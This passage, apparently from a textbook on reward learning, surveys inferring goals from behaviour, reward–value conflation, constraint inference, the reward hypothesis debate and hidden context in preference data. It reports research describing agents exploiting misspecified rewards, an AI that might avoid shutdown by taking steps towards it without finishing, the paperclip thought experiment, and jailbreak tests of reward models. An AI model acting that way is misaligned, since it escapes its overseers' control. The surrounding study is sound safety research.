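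Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Alice also determines her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the first three rows are her policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as possible. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so we can't use simplicity to choose between those two either.

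The sensible pair is probably more complex than the first three because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so choosing one sensible pair takes information that isn't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is more complex, but they present this as a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language where the sensible pair has the shortest program.

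Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because many assumptions are possible between assuming nothing about the planner and assuming that all mistakes are random. People regularly judge each other's aims and errors, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Other researchers have made progress by assuming particular biases. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as failing to look far ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention an attempt to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it until it fits an agent with systematic biases.

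Modest assumptions exclude the strange pairs. If Alice usually does better by her own standards than she would by acting at random, we can exclude the anti-greedy and reversed pairs. If she would act differently with different rewards, we can also exclude the indifferent planner. The greedy pair is consistent with both assumptions, so excluding it requires a limit on the reward function, like the one that ruled out the twitching robot's trivial utilities. For instance, we could assume that rewards depend only on a few kinds of outcome. These assumptions don't show how strong her biases are, but they can be enough to show that she wants to be healthy.

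The argument applies equally to AI agents, although an observer may have evidence beyond their behaviour. If a chess program searches through possible moves, the observer can find the planner by reading the code. But a neural network trained on whole tasks may have no separate planner and reward to find.

### Judging an unfinished stretch of behaviour

Beliefs cause a similar problem when people compare short clips of an agent at work. A clip ends before the task does, so a judge may prefer it because of what she expects to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. Each step has a reward of −1. In clip A the robot takes one step away from the treasure, and in clip B it takes two steps towards it. The usual method adds up the rewards in each clip, giving −1 for A and −2 for B,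 and so predicts that the judge will prefer A. Most people would prefer B because it brings the robot closer to the treasure.

A judge could still prefer A if she thought the grid wrapped around, so that a robot going off the left edge came back on the right, next to the treasure. She would have the same goal as a judge who prefers B but different beliefs about the grid.

An earlier proposal scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. This score, the cumulative advantage, takes the future into account but assumes the judge understands the environment. If she wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, a program using the correct layout will infer from her choice of A that something on the left is valuable.

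Marklund and Van Roy instead use the bootstrapped return, which adds the judge's estimate of what the final state is worth:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The program learns both r and V from a judge's choices, and V doesn't have to be correct. A judge who thinks the grid wraps around has a high V at the left edge, and the program can learn this without putting a reward there. Similarly, a chess player may like clips where her side captures the queen. If she only cares about winning, capturing the queen should raise V but not r.

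The program can separate r from V because r counts at every step, while V counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the judge's choice depends only on the rewards along the way.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. The judge must rank complete futures, including uncertain ones, by some reward function. She must also prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. She may imagine that future wrongly, as long as her picture of it is consistent and the starting point doesn't affect how things go in the long run. Then some r and V fit all her choices between clips, and the r in any such pair ranks complete futures as she does. Her beliefs affect r only by adding the same constant everywhere.

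They also tested the method on two simulated judges. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there, but one believed the robot could walk through a wall and emerge on the opposite side. Each judge compared pairs of short walks that ended in different squares. The program recovered the shared reward function from either judge's choices. About 15,000 comparisons brought the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. Learning was slower when the judges' estimates of the future were larger relative to the rewards, and faster when both walks ended in the same square.

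The next table shows when each method learns rewards that match the judge's goals, given unlimited comparisons. The rows give the score the judge uses, and the columns give the score the program assumes.

| Judge uses | Program assumes summed rewards | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
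| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row. But the judges in the simulation were programs that chose exactly as the method assumes, and human judges may not. The method separates goals only from beliefs about what happens after the clip. If a judge misunderstands what she sees in the clip, as Sam did with the wasabi, r can still include her mistake.

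### When a means gets its own reward

Marklund and colleagues show that confusing r with V can lead to the worst possible behaviour once an agent maximises the learned reward. The mistake may seem harmless because, if a program rewards the robot for reaching the midpoint, the robot still has a reason to go the right way.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. From there it can reach the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. One more step takes it to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and then it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state has only a small probability of success, but the agent can stay at the instrumental goal as long as it likes.

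Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 98 steps on average. A full round then takes 100 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose also that a learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the instrumental goal instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 105, or 1.05 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

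A tiny error in the learned reward can get the agent stuck. Marklund and colleagues consider learned rewards that mix the true reward with the value of each state, and call the share of value in the mix the degree of conflation. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once this share exceeds about 2%. They also prove that however small the share is, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and leaving the common state is hard enough.

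The usual method of reward learning can produce much more than a small share. Suppose judges compare single steps from the same state and care about what comes next, but the program assumes they only add up rewards. The reward of the first state cancels out, so the program explains each choice by the reward of the state the agent moves into. With unlimited data, it learns the value of every state and treats that value as the reward. If M is 100, an agent trained on this reward gets stuck. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

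In the delivery robot's case, potential shaping avoided this problem by taking back the bonus whenever the robot left the midpoint. If the robot instead kept the bonus each time, it could earn 0.45 on every other step by repeatedly going back and returning to the midpoint. Its return would be about 2.4, compared with 0.9 for finishing the task, so it would never finish.

The problem arises when an agent can rarely reach its final goal but can easily return to a state that leads towards it and brings little or no reward in itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and a level ends once she completes it. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from people, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. An older program that learned to ride a bicycle got rewards for moving closer to its destination,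 and it ended up circling it without arriving.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Real therapists first ask patients to resist the urge for a minute, then gradually extend the time. A system rewarded for each short success, but not after the patient is cured, might never move on to longer periods. The researchers also describe a new way an AI system might come to avoid shutdown. If its developers want it to shut down and the learned reward favours steps towards shutdown, the system may keep taking such steps without ever completing the last one.

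The theorems about getting stuck cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments, but they concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The game agent at the top of the ladder suggests that the problem can occur without an exact mixture.

### Shared limits and individual aims

With several demonstrators, one can also look for what their behaviour has in common. Drivers on the same roads obey the same speed limits, but some want to arrive quickly and others want a pleasant view. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to recover both the shared constraints and the individual preferences without knowing which demonstrator produced which recording.

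The MOCI method assumes that all demonstrators respond to the same features of the environment but weight them differently, and that none ever enters a forbidden state. It repeats three steps several times. First, it estimates how likely each recording is to come from each type of demonstrator. Next, it adjusts each type's weights to fit the recordings that probably belong to that type. Finally, it marks one state that nobody visited as forbidden if that makes the recordings sufficiently more probable. A square of water that lies on everyone's best route but never appears in a recording is a strong candidate.

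Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on a small grid with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and forbidden water. Two simulated demonstrators, one preferring grass and the other rocks, walked from one corner to the opposite corner. Each supplied ten walks, which the researchers shuffled together without labels. MOCI found a strong preference for grass in one type of demonstrator and for rocks in the other, and a negative weight on water in both. On a 5 × 5 grid, its mean squared error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all demonstrators have the same goals.

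The method also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither demonstrator happened to go there. These errors became rarer with more walks and slightly more common on larger grids, where 20 walks cover a smaller share of the squares. Even where the demonstrators avoided water, their goals remain in some doubt, because someone who dislikes water enough will avoid it as reliably as someone who is forbidden to enter it. To tell them apart, an observer would have to make the dry route so long that someone who merely dislikes water would rather cross the water.

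The evidence for two types is also weak. Shah and colleagues reran MOCI on 50 sets of mixed walks, once with two types and once with one. The average log-likelihood per walk was −203.70 with two types and −203.73 with one. They report that this difference is statistically significant, but it makes 20 walks only about twice as probable with two types as with one. The error for forbidden squares was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, so most of the advantage over the earlier methods can't come from distinguishing the demonstrators. MOCI must also be given the number of types in advance. If that number is wrong, it may merge different aims into one distorted set of weights, or split one demonstrator's aims in two.

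## The case that one reward can represent several goals, and its limits

Even if an observer knew exactly how an agent with several goals ranks every course of action open to it, a single reward function might not be able to express that ranking. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that it could. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

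Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further in *Reward is enough*, which Sutton co-wrote, and argue that reward maximisation can account for intelligence and all the abilities that come with it. For example, a squirrel needs many abilities to get as much food as possible, and a kitchen robot needs many to keep a kitchen clean. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They quote the claim in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

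### Why several goals might need only one number

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) considers a self-driving taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The taxi has to choose a route even if these goals seem hard to reduce to one number. If it takes a fast route over one that uses less energy, it has settled that trade-off, whether or not anyone wrote down how to weigh the two. An agent that settles all its trade-offs consistently has a single ranking of its options, however many goals went into it.

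John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's ranking of gambles is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and continuity, the agent chooses as if it maximised the expected value of one utility function. Continuity means that if the agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is as good as the banana. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. Each gamble gives the same prize if the coin shows heads but a different prize if it shows tails, so the agent should choose the gamble with the better prize for tails.

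In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what the overall utility function must look like when it combines several others. He had a society of individuals in mind, but the theorem also applies to an agent with several goals. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the premises. Each goal ranks gambles by the expected value of its own utility function, the agent as a whole does the same, and all of them use the same probabilities. The agent also satisfies Pareto indifference, which means that if two courses of action are equally good for every goal, the agent is indifferent between them. Its overall utility is then a weighted sum of the goals' utilities plus a constant:

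$$V = c + \sum_i w_i V_i$$

For example, one plan for the taxi might score 10 for safety and 2 for punctuality, and another 6 and 8. A coin toss between them has expected scores of 8 and 5, so by Pareto indifference it is exactly as good as a plan that scores 8 and 5 for certain. The coin toss's utility must also be the average of the two plans' overall utilities. So whenever one plan's scores lie halfway between those of two others, its overall utility is halfway between theirs. The same reasoning applies to uneven gambles, so overall utility must be a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant.

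The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which are the same in every situation. It also depends heavily on Pareto indifference. The agent that multiplies the square of a report's accuracy by its speed violates this premise, because it prefers a gamble where high accuracy and high speed occur together to one where they occur separately, even when both gambles offer the same chances of each accuracy score and each speed score. The agent still maximises the expected value of a single utility function, so one number can represent goals that are complements, though not as a sum of separate utilities for each goal.

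### Dividing utility among the steps

A reward function has to divide the utility of a whole history among its steps. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can always do this by defining the reward for each step as the utility that step adds to the history so far. But this reward can depend on everything that happened before, so the agent or its trainer may need to remember all of it. A robot with four possible moves at each step has over a trillion possible 20-step histories. Developers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

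Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work out when a Markov reward is enough. They start with a condition called memorylessness, which means that the way the agent reached its present state never changes how it ranks the possible futures. If step t comes first and τ is the rest of the history, the utility is then

$$u(t\cdot\tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$$

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. For example, a waiter robot that spills half its coffees might get a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 0.5, because whatever it does next will benefit half as many people. If the rest of its round would have been worth 10, the utility is now −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4. The robot still ranks its routes in the same order, but less depends on which one it takes.

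An ordinary sum of rewards has no such multipliers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, additivity, to get such a sum. Additivity implies that when part of a task is already fixed, the agent can plan the rest without considering that part. The waiter robot violates additivity because the spill changes how much is at stake later.

Bowling and colleagues allow multipliers between 0 and 1, which act as a discount rate that can vary from step to step. Their condition, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting step t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their utility by that step's multiplier, γ(t). If γ(t) is 1 and the agent has an even chance of each future, it doesn't care which of them step t would delay, even if it strongly prefers one of them. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such a discount rate can represent an agent's preferences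 exactly when those preferences satisfy this condition and von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

In their view, this theorem states which goals the reward hypothesis covers, so it neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes". Completeness already rules out some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that if we accept the hypothesis, a reward function can only encode goals that can always be compared. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the person who can't rank poverty in a democracy against security without political freedom.

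### Fairness, constraints and priority

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study agents that have a separate reward function for each goal and rank policies by some rule that combines the goals' expected returns. They prove that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum can:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$$

The scalar reward has to rank all policies correctly, including those that involve chance. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that making one given policy optimal would be much easier, since developers could reward the agent for following it. Skalse and Abate require a ranking of all policies because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

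One rule that fails this test is to maximise the return of whichever goal the policy serves worst. Suppose an AI assistant has two goals, to help Ana and to help Chen. Policy A helps only Ana, policy C helps only Chen, and the assistant can also toss a fair coin to choose between the two policies.

| Policy | Expected return for Ana | Expected return for Chen | Return of the worse-served goal |
|---|---|---|---|
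| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An assistant that maximises the lower of its two goals' expected returns strictly prefers the coin toss to both A and C. No scalar reward can produce this preference. If a scalar reward gives A an expected return of 5 and C an expected return of 3, it gives the coin toss 4. The coin toss always gets the average of A's and C's expected returns, so it can tie with them when they are equal but can never beat both.

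A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that the assistant is being unreasonable. Once the coin has landed, one person gets 4 and the other gets nothing, just as under A or C. If the assistant is indifferent between A and C, independence requires it to be indifferent between either of them and the coin toss. But many people would think the coin toss is fairer because it gives both Ana and Chen a chance. The defender could include the toss in the description of the outcome, so that "Ana was helped after a fair toss" differs from "Ana was helped". A reward function could then reward the toss itself. This works only because somebody has already decided that fair tosses are valuable.

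Constraints can also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible but must not, on average, use more charge than it gains. It can make 2 deliveries with no change in charge, or 5 deliveries with a loss of 1 unit. It prefers the 2 deliveries because the other plan breaks the rule. A third plan makes 1 delivery and gains 1 unit. An even mixture of the 2-delivery plan and the third plan averages 1.5 deliveries and gains half a unit. An even mixture of the 5-delivery plan and the third plan averages 3 deliveries and breaks even, so the robot prefers this mixture. This violates independence because mixing both original plans with the same third plan reversed the robot's preference.

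Strict priority violates continuity instead. Suppose a robot cares first about not spilling coffee and only then about saving time. A scalar reward can come close to this by making a spill as bad as a 1,000-minute delay. But the robot would then accept an extra spill risk of 1 in 2,000 to save one minute, since that risk is only as bad as a half-minute delay. With a bigger penalty it would accept only smaller risks, but no finite penalty gives strict priority. Whether this matters depends on how small the risks in the robot's choices are.

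### Goals with different time horizons

Goals that are simple to add up at one moment can still cause problems if they discount the future differently. Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the play goal has a discount rate of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, and the work goal has a discount rate of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the plan's values for the two goals.

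| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … = 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

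Pitis proves that this problem is general. He adds dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's premises, which means that the agent will still want tomorrow what it wants today for tomorrow. If every goal has some weight and the goals can have different discount rates, no overall ranking satisfies all the conditions. The agent as a whole has to discount at 0.5 when two plans differ only on the play goal, and at 0.9 when they differ only on the work goal. The conflict disappears if all goals have the same discount rate.

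The case matters for any system that serves several people. Pitis mentions a household robot that has to combine the preferences of Alice and her husband Bob, who may well differ in patience.

### What memory can fix

The agent could stop procrastinating if it remembered that it had already played. Pitis gives it this memory by multiplying each goal's weight by that goal's discount rate after every step. Both weights start at 1, and after a day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the second day, always working is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan and works. It has to remember only one extra number for each goal, the goal's current weight. Treating these weights as part of the agent's current state makes its reward Markov again.

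Memory also helps with goals that concern how choices fit together. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, and provides efficient algorithms that check whether a task is expressible and construct a reward if it is. Bowling and colleagues discuss one of the paper's examples, in which an agent should take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state.

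Consistency poses the same problem. Suppose an AI editor has to spell "colour" and then "centre", and should use either British or American spelling for both. If the two consistent policies each earn 10, the rewards for the four possible spellings add up to 20. The two inconsistent policies combine the same four rewards differently, so they also earn 20 between them, and at least one earns 10 or more. No Markov reward can therefore make both consistent policies better than both inconsistent ones unless the state records how the editor spelled the first word, in which case developers can reward a match.

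Adding memory to the state only partly solves the problem of representing fairness. Suppose the assistant can help either Ana or Chen by 1 unit on each of four days. Without memory, a reward can't make taking turns better than always helping the same person. If the state includes how much help each has received, developers can give a reward at the end equal to the smaller total. Taking turns then gets a reward of 2, and always helping Ana gets 0. But tossing a coin on the first day to decide whom to help on all four days also gets 0, because one person receives no help. A reward that uses memory can favor an equal division of help, but it can't favor giving each person a fair chance unless it rewards the toss itself.

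Attitudes to risk raise a related difficulty. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 units of return to an even chance of 11 units or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. Economists explain this with a utility function that has diminishing returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount rate is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can make the return of every possible history equal its utility under such a function. A second reward can only rescale the original returns or shift them all by the same amount. *Reward is enough* claims that a scalar reward can represent risk aversion, but this requires a reward that depends on the past or an environment with a special structure. For example, if only one path leads to each state, the state already reveals the past.

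All these solutions have drawbacks. Recording the entire past makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of that past. Recording a few numbers takes little memory, but somebody has to know which numbers matter. Pitis's solution also lets the first day's preferences override all later ones. If the agent's owner comes to value an occasional day off, the agent will still work forever.

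Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade. In one calculation, the preferences shift over ten days towards occasional play. With one rate of fading, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Valued from the first day, this plan is worth 3.105 instead of 3.200. The right rate depends on how much past preferences should count, which the theorems don't determine.

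Some rewards also work only in the environment they were designed for. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction to always stay *able* to return to the start, which doesn't require the agent to go back. In a known building, developers could list every room from which there is no way back and penalise entering it. If someone then locks a door, the list is wrong. They prove that every goal of this kind has a suitable reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

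### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues consider maximising cumulative reward to be the general problem, and methods for several goals to be solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues think the single reward is the special case. They are right that a method that can handle lists of rewards can also handle a single reward, which is a list with one entry. But an agent with a list still needs a way to compare lists before it can act. If its comparisons satisfy the conditions that Bowling and colleagues identified, a single reward would rank its options the same way.

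Vamplew and colleagues also object that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose the assistant can't toss a coin but can follow a policy B that gives Ana and Chen 1.5 each. With weights w and 1 − w, B is always worth 1.5, while the better of A and C is worth at least 2. So no choice of weights will make the assistant choose B, though it is the only policy that helps both people. Developers can still get B from a scalar reward by rewarding B directly, but then they have to work out the right compromise before training, which may be the hardest part of the task.

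The dispute extends to biology, where Vamplew and colleagues argue that natural selection favours reproductive success but has produced animals that pursue food, water, social contact and sex. The weights of these goals also change, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. A defender of scalar reward can include hunger in the state and let the reward for eating depend on it. Vamplew and colleagues add that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and conclude that a single reward signal could not combine the two. Pitis's construction suggests that it could if the animal's state tracks the changing weights.

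Silver and colleagues describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation. One final goal would then lead to many instrumental goals. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the one in a well-known thought experiment, which enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They would rather give a powerful agent several goals, including safety, that it has to balance.

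They concede that an agent trained on one reward could develop several internal rewards, as animals did. They still favour specifying several because they expect developers to find this easier than designing one number that captures everything they care about. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert also favour several rewards in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, but warn that developers then have to put them on comparable scales so that one doesn't dominate the rest.

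### Two senses of "represent"

The two sides partly address different questions, because a reward can "represent" several goals in two senses. In the first, an agent that maximises the reward makes the choices that the goals call for. In the second, someone who knows the reward can tell the goals apart and see how they are related. The theorems about what a scalar reward can express concern the first sense.

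A reward can produce the right behaviour without showing what the separate goals are. Suppose a taxi gets points for safety and punctuality, and its reward is the total. One route earns 6 points for safety and 2 for punctuality, and another earns 4 for each, so both get a reward of 8. The total is enough to choose well as long as the two goals count equally, but nobody can recover the separate points from it. A taxi with only one goal could also get a reward of 8, much as the count of usable reports matched a weighted sum of accuracy and speed.

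The difference matters when priorities change. If the owner decides to count punctuality double, the first route is worth 6 + 2 × 2 = 10 and the second 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. A taxi that kept separate scores can switch to the second route at once, while one that learned only the totals has to learn again from new rewards. Vamplew and colleagues add that separate scores make it possible to explain a decision, for instance by showing how much safety the taxi gave up to arrive on time and what it would have done with different weights.

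A comment on the essay by Smith and colleagues makes the same distinction. The commenter points out that if an agent calculates a list of values V and then combines them with a function S, one could equally say that it has the single objective S(V). He still sees advantages in keeping the list, because people can inspect V and change S while the agent is running.

However, a list of rewards shows only which goals the developers had in mind. The trained system may have others, and a system trained on a single number may have several. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* leaves to future work whether rewards can induce the right "attributes of cognition, not just behavior". Evolution gives some reason for doubt. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproductive success could not tell that animals get thirsty or look after their friends.

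## What is lost when comparisons are fitted with one reward

The developers of a taxi can score safety and punctuality separately because they know how to measure both. Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers use preference-based reward learning. They fit a reward to raters' choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot further towards answers with high rewards. Researchers can fit numbers to a finished system's own choices in the same way.

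In both cases the record shows only which option won each comparison. It leaves out the goal the chooser had in mind and, usually, any doubt about whether either option was better.

### Unrecorded goals

Suppose raters compare two answers, X and Y, and each judgement follows one of two goals. In 60% of judgements the rater wants a short answer, and X is better than Y by 1 unit of utility. In the other 40% she wants an accurate answer, and Y is better than X by 10 units. Nobody records which goal she had in mind.

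If the worse answer is worth 0 each time, X has an average utility of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and Y has 0.4 × 10 = 4. But X wins 60% of the comparisons, because a rater who wants brevity picks X however small its advantage. The Bradley–Terry model fits these comparisons best when the reward for X exceeds the reward for Y by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would not change the ranking.

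This result depends on raters always picking the better answer by their current goal. If their choices within each goal followed the Bradley–Terry model, X would win 73% of the brevity judgements and almost none of the accuracy judgements, or about 44% overall, so Y would get the higher reward. The size of a small gap can therefore be estimated from noisy choices, but gaps of 10 and 20 units would still look the same.

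*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's goal, identity or mood, or the day of the week. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which hurts the students who need them far more than it helps the others.

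Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by their Borda count, which is also the name of a voting rule:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons between options a and b that a wins, and |𝒜| is the number of options. An option's Borda count is therefore its average win rate.

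The fitted reward therefore depends on which other options are in the dataset. Suppose we add an answer Z. Raters who want brevity rank X first, Y second and Z third, and raters who want accuracy rank Y first, Z second and X third.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 120% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 140% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 40% |

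The best-fitting rewards are now about 0.3 for Y, 0 for X and −1.2 for Z. Y now has a higher reward than X, although X is still preferred in 60% of comparisons between them and neither answer has changed.

The Borda count can also be calculated one goal at a time, by finding the share of all options that a given option beats under each goal, then averaging these shares over the judgements. Each goal contributes only an option's rank, so a goal with high stakes counts no more than a trivial one if both are behind the same number of judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be an advantage, since it would be dangerous to let a few people with extreme preferences decide everything.

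The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context shifts each option's utility by a random amount, drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution for every option. But no method can guarantee a match from comparisons alone. If Y had been better by only 1 unit for raters who want accuracy, X would have had the higher average utility, 0.6 against 0.4, but the raters would still have made the same choices.

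### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each option a range of possible utilities instead of one number. In one version of their method, distributional preference learning, a program learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option and predicts that a beats b with probability

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

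where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins 92% of comparisons. If both are 2, it wins only 64%. Another version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labelling the combined data to show which goal lay behind each judgement. They also collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one.

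| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness | r², mean and deviation | r², spaced values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The last two columns give r² for the two versions of distributional preference learning. This is the estimated share of the variation in utility that the answers account for, so a low value suggests that something else influenced the judgements. In both versions, r² was lowest for the mixed data, as it should be.

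The method can't identify the hidden context or the number of goals. One version gave an r² of 0.53 with two goals, and the other gave the same value with only one, so r² is informative only for comparing datasets using the same version.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to penalise answers on which the goals disagree, scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. With this penalty, the version with spaced values preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of jailbreaks and judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy. Without it, that version preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of jailbreaks, which is worse than the ordinary reward model.

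### Several people or several goals

Much of the research on this problem concerns disagreement between people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for training a language model on one reward when groups of raters have different preferences. They compare how well the trained model serves a group with how well a model trained for that group alone would serve it. This gap is at least

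$$C\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

where η is the group's share of the judgements, ϵ measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the others, and C depends on the training set-up. With two groups that supply 90% and 10% of the judgements, the guaranteed minimum is nine times as large for the minority.

In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, most of the simulated raters of film reviews preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting raters into groups, learning a reward for each group and training the model to maximise the reward of the group it serves worst.

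If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, any model that gives everyone the same answer must disappoint at least one of them, whatever reward it was trained on, so "impossibility" is too strong a word for the result. The result is useful because it shows that with a single reward, the guaranteed loss is larger for the smaller group.

These results do not apply directly to an agent with several goals, because nobody can record which goal produced each choice the way a company can record which person made each judgement. There may not even be a single goal that produced it. The agent that scores reports as 3 × accuracy + 2 × speed uses both goals every time. One reward fits all its choices between reports correctly, but the fit does not recover the two separate goals.

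When an agent follows different goals in different contexts, failing to record the context distorts the fit. William, the fruit-eater, forgets his manners when there is chocolate in the bowl, so he would look inconsistent to an observer who didn't record the chocolate. If manners governed only 10% of his choices, a reward that ignored manners would treat nobody unfairly, but it would predict those choices badly.

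Unlike goals, people also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Under the Borda count, a rater can sometimes get a better result by claiming to dislike an answer that competes with her favourite.

### When neither option is better

A rater may also find two answers incomparable, for instance because one is more accurate and the other is shorter. If she has to choose anyway, the record will contain a preference she doesn't have.

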